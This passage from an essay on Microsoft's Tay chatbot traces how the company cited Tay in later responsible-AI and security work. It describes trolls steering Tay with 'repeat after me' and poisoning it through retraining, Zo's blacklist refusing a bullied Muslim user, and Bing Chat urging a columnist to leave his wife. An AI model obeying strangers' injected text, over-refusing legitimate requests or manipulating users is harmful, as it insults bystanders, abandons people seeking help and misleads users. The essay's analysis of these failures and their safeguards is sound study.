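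Many of Lee's critics would agree that the problem is social. Parrish explained in Autostraddle that language does harm through the intention behind it, whereas a program has little except the words to work from. If the problem is social, it matters whom the designers consult. Lee's "diverse user groups" may or may not have included people who had been through a harassment campaign. Leigh Alexander of the Guardian, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, saw Tay as a sign that the industry was not listening to the women already working in it. Parrish observed that designers who never ask who their audience will be end up making things for people like themselves.

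The harder objection is that Tay's failure hurt people outside Microsoft. After Tay called Quinn a "whore", Quinn wrote to the designers, "it's not you paying for your failure", in a tweet that Business Insider reproduced. Quinn added that the people it did hurt already had enough to deal with. Miller and colleagues think that a university's review board, which has to approve research on people, would probably have objected to Tay. They think Microsoft should have regulated what went into the bot and recruited people who agreed to take part.

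They also present Candid as a good example. It was a social network whose software learned to score users' posts as positive or negative and held back the worst. The software published nothing of its own, so it could learn from conversations without insulting anyone. That would have been a safer way to do research on language, but Microsoft could not have used it to find out whether Americans would enjoy talking with a bot.

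Azhar made the best case for Lee's view. He told Business Insider that AI systems will have to learn somewhere like the real world, and that Twitter was fairly harmless compared with a stock market or a hospital. This is a good argument for some kind of public trial, but a much weaker one for the trial Microsoft ran, because the company could have kept Tay on the messaging app Kik for a few weeks, or on a locked Twitter account with invited adults. People would still have shared screenshots, but Tay would not have insulted strangers from a public account.

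Lee wrote that developers must enter public forums with great caution and learn there without offending people, but he did not explain how. The mistakes Microsoft proposed to learn from were offensive tweets, which people had already read by the time anyone could learn from them.

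## How did Microsoft use Tay in its later responsible AI work?

In a passage of his apology that Bryson quotes, Lee promised that Microsoft would "take this lesson forward". Some executives have since said that the failure changed how Microsoft works. The company's security researchers use Tay as an example of an attack, but that doesn't mean Tay led to their work. Many of Microsoft's later rules would have helped with a bot like Tay, although the company didn't mention it when announcing them. Press accounts tend to combine all this into a story that Tay taught Microsoft to be responsible. That is probably partly true, but the story relies heavily on executives' later statements.

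### What executives credited to Tay

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, emailed the Tay team after the failure. "Keep pushing, and know that I am with you," he wrote, according to Jobs & Hire's *Microsoft CEO Sent A Remarkable Email To Employees After An Epic Failure* (2017), which took the text from USA Today. He asked the team to accept criticism in the right spirit and to have "deep empathy for anyone hurt by Tay". The email suggests he didn't want his staff to become afraid of experimenting. The published excerpts contain no new test or rule.

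By 2017 Nadella was giving Tay a larger role, saying that it "has had a great influence on how Microsoft is approaching AI", according to Wikipedia's article on the bot. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said that designers need principles that let them control the AI they create. IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* presented this as a lesson from the chatbot. Nadella was in a good position to know what had influenced the company, but outsiders would find it hard to check a principle like this because it doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular safeguard.

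Diana Kelley, a senior Microsoft security executive, told a conference in Singapore in 2019 that learning from Tay had been "a really important part" of expanding the team's knowledge. In an interview at the same event, she recommended that lawyers and privacy experts work on machine learning models alongside engineers. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft talks up benefits and pitfalls of machine learning in security* reports the interview but does not mention Tay.

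Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote about Tay in *Tools and Weapons* (2019), a book he co-wrote with Carol Ann Browne. According to GeekWire, Smith was on holiday when he received an email from a lawyer in Beverly Hills who represented Taylor Swift. The lawyer argued that the public closely associated the name "Tay" with the singer, and that using it for the bot was misleading and broke federal and state law. Microsoft's trademark lawyers disagreed, but the company didn't want a fight and had plenty of other names to choose from. The bot's behavior turned out to be a bigger problem than its name. Smith concluded, in GeekWire's paraphrase, that Tay had taught Microsoft about cultural differences and the need for stronger AI safeguards.

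Microsoft also cites Tay in its own training material. *Prepare for responsible AI*, a lesson for business leaders, says that Tay "reinforced the need to anticipate misuse and design safeguards from day one". The lesson calls Twitter "X", so Microsoft must have written or revised it after the site changed its name in 2023. The modest word "reinforced" is probably right, since Lee had said the team was preparing for abuse before the launch.

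The speakers drew rather different lessons from the same 16 hours. Nadella talked about accountability, Kelley about what a team knows, and Smith about culture and safeguards. All of these lessons could be right, but their differences also suggest that Tay had become a convenient example for whatever point a Microsoft executive was making.

### Tay as an example of an attack

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning systems and six kinds of failure that involve no attacker. It uses Tay as an example of data poisoning. According to the paper, Microsoft fed "a fraction of the past conversations" back into the bot's training, which tainted later conversations.

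This detail is unusually specific for a document with Microsoft authors, and they could have asked the people who built Tay, so it makes it more likely that Tay did learn from its users. However, the document cites Lee's apology, which contains no such detail. The document also doesn't say how large the fraction was or whether it included the trolls' messages.

The paper treats Tay only as the victim of an attack, which leaves out Microsoft's own part in the failure. Two of the paper's categories that involve no attacker fit Tay at least as well. One is incomplete testing, where developers don't try a system in realistic conditions. The other is distributional shift, where a system tested in one environment can't cope with a different one. Microsoft's move from XiaoIce in China to Tay on Twitter looks a lot like distributional shift.

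According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft used their classification of failures, in which Tay is one example among many, to revise its development process across the company. They report that engineers who build machine learning systems now need a threat model before release. A threat model sets out how someone could attack a system and what the defences are. For Tay, somebody would have had to write down that strangers would try to make the bot say vile things, and then explain what would stop them.

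In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, an article on the security news site Dark Reading, opens with Tay, which it dates to May instead of March 2016, and reports that Microsoft "mined its experience" with the bot for the matrix. The matrix does have an entry on Tay, but Microsoft gave other reasons for the project in its own announcement. It had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years, and 25 of the 28 organisations it surveyed said they lacked the right tools to protect theirs. The matrix gives security analysts a shared vocabulary but doesn't require developers to do anything, so by itself it would have done little to protect Tay.

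Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) also calls Tay an early case of data poisoning, but the attack it describes is users dictating text to Tay with "repeat after me". Its advice that companies monitor their systems for unusual or excessive requests is better than its example, since a sudden run of messages beginning "repeat after me" would have been easy to spot.

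### Rules that do not mention Tay

Some of Microsoft's other documents seem to refer to Tay without naming it. The company announced its paper *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft* as a guide to protecting AI from "abuse, trolling, and extraction".

The phrase comes from a post on Microsoft's security blog. On the paper's download page, Microsoft (2024) adds that the paper contains lessons from its AI-based products and online services. Neither description names Tay. Trolling is an unusual concern for a security paper and may have been included because of Tay, but Microsoft could also have learned from XiaoIce, Cortana and Zo.

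Microsoft (2018) published ten guidelines for chatbots in November of that year, with an introduction by Lili Cheng, who ran its conversational AI work. Cheng traced the guidelines back to Comic Chat, a graphical chat program she had helped develop in 1995, and to recent work on Cortana and Zo. She left out Tay, the best-known chatbot Microsoft had made. She advised keeping a bot to its job. For example, a bot that takes pizza orders should avoid race, gender, religion and politics.

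Microsoft's *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* expands on this. It says developers should filter both what users write and what the bot replies, treat open conversation as high-risk and monitor it heavily, and never leave moderation entirely to bots. Under these rules, people would have had to monitor Tay from its first tweet.

But Cheng stressed that the guidelines were only guidelines. Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* shows how the company applied them to a marketing assistant that emails potential customers and passes difficult replies to a person. The guidelines are much easier to follow for a bot with one narrow task than for a bot like Tay, whose whole purpose was to chat about anything.

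A year later, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gave Microsoft's engineers a list of questions for security reviews. Several apply to Tay's case: whether the system trains on what users supply, what trolling would look like and how the team would respond, and whether an attacker could embarrass the company by forcing the product to do something. The questions don't mention Tay, but the guidance follows the classification by Siva Kumar and colleagues, which does, so Tay probably had some influence on them.

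Another question in the guidance is whether a team can return to an earlier version of a model after someone has contaminated its data. If users had taught Tay to be abusive, Microsoft could have used this ability to restore the bot to its state on launch morning. Doing so would not have removed the echo command, which was presumably already in the bot by then.

Microsoft also created bodies to review its AI. The Aether Committee, set up in 2017, brought together staff from engineering, research and sales, but could only advise. The Office of Responsible AI was later given the power to set and enforce policy. It reviews "sensitive" projects, including any that could harm users physically, psychologically or materially. Tay should have qualified for such a review, although a reviewer who considered only users might have overlooked the risk to other people, such as Zoë Quinn, whom the bot publicly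 insulted.

IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes these policies as safeguards against a repeat of Tay, and calls the bot a wake-up call for a company that had few internal rules for AI. That is the journalist's interpretation, and Natasha Crampton, the head of the office, doesn't mention Tay in the remarks the article quotes. At the time, her team was still testing the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. The version Microsoft published in 2022 requires teams to assess a system's likely impact early in development, including the harm that misuse could do. That requirement is close to the question Quinn had said every design team should ask.

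### Zo

Microsoft's products are a better test of what the company had learned than its documents. In December 2016, less than nine months after Tay, it released the chatbot Zo, starting on the messaging app Kik, where each reply went to one person or a small group instead of all of Twitter. Microsoft also programmed Zo to avoid politics, race and religion, as GeekWire notes. Zo's topic blacklist was far broader than Tay's. Tay probably influenced these precautions, but that is an inference from the timing.

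The blacklist let through some offensive answers and blocked some harmless conversations. In July 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent". Microsoft replied that such answers were rare and that it had taken steps to prevent them. A year later Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin wrote in Quartz that Zo was sympathetic when she said she sometimes got bullied, but refused to talk about religion when she said she got bullied for being Muslim.

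A filter that reacts to the word "Muslim" blocks requests for comfort as well as insults. It will most often block members of the groups it is supposed to protect, because they have the most reason to mention those groups. Still, Zo ran until 2019 without a scandal on Tay's scale. The more private setting may have helped as much as the blacklist, since a bad reply to one person does less damage and gives trolls a smaller audience.

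### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, which used a language model from OpenAI. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it became hostile or declared its feelings for them, sometimes calling itself Sydney, its internal code name. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

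This failure differed from Tay's because Roose dictated none of those words and no troll had to corrupt the model's training beforehand. A model of this type bases each reply on the conversation so far, so if the exchange becomes strange, the next reply is likely to be stranger still. Starting a new conversation clears the earlier text. A topic blacklist like Zo's would have helped little, because a general chatbot can't simply refuse to discuss love and marriage.

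Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February the company limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, then relaxed the limits over the following weeks. It didn't mention Tay in its posts about the problem or the limits.

The company had made some progress since 2016. It let people in from a waiting list, and it had a simple way to contain the fault without shutting down the whole service. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Roose a familiar explanation for missing the fault, saying that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept, because Roose's conversation took about two hours and a tester could have held a similar one. Microsoft also knew from XiaoIce that people enjoy talking to chatbots at length. Conversations with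 the Chinese bot averaged 23 turns, more than four times the limit the company now set on Bing.

### Microsoft's approach in 2026

Microsoft's current advice on threat modeling starts with an admission much like Lee's: "We cannot anticipate every misuse or emergent behavior in AI systems." Lee concluded that developers must learn from mistakes, often in public. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* instead tells developers to assume that some failures will happen and to take steps beforehand to limit the damage. Miller and colleagues made a similar argument for taking precautions against surprises.

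Microsoft's guidance explains why even very rare faults matter in a large service. A fault that appears once in a million replies would probably not have shown up in Tay's 96,000 tweets, but it would appear about a thousand times a day in a service that sends a billion replies daily. Testers would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Microsoft therefore tells teams to rank risks by severity and to use likelihood only to decide how to respond. Rare but severe failures may need a person to step in, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

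Several of the recommended controls would have helped Tay. Checks on outputs could have stopped many of the slurs, and a limit on the rate of messages would have contained the flood of 30 March. The guidance also suggests that teams prepare to switch off a single feature, which would have let staff disable "repeat after me" on the first evening and leave the rest of the bot running while they looked for other faults. Microsoft justifies these controls by pointing to the unpredictability of generative AI and the difficulty such systems have in separating instructions from other text, and doesn't cite Tay as a reason.

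Microsoft is also recruiting more outsiders to look for faults. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announces a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities on six continents. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, a kind of test Lee never mentioned in connection with Tay.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that its main aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. It prohibits models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out offensive cyber operations or trying to evade human oversight. According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), Microsoft said it was acting now because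 of a series of recent hacking campaigns by AI agents.

Tay had nearly the opposite problem from those agents. It didn't resist human control, and many of its worst tweets appeared because it did exactly what strangers told it to. A rule about human control helps with a bot like that only if it also settles which humans the bot should obey. Microsoft is not yet training models on the draft. It plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it from 2027.
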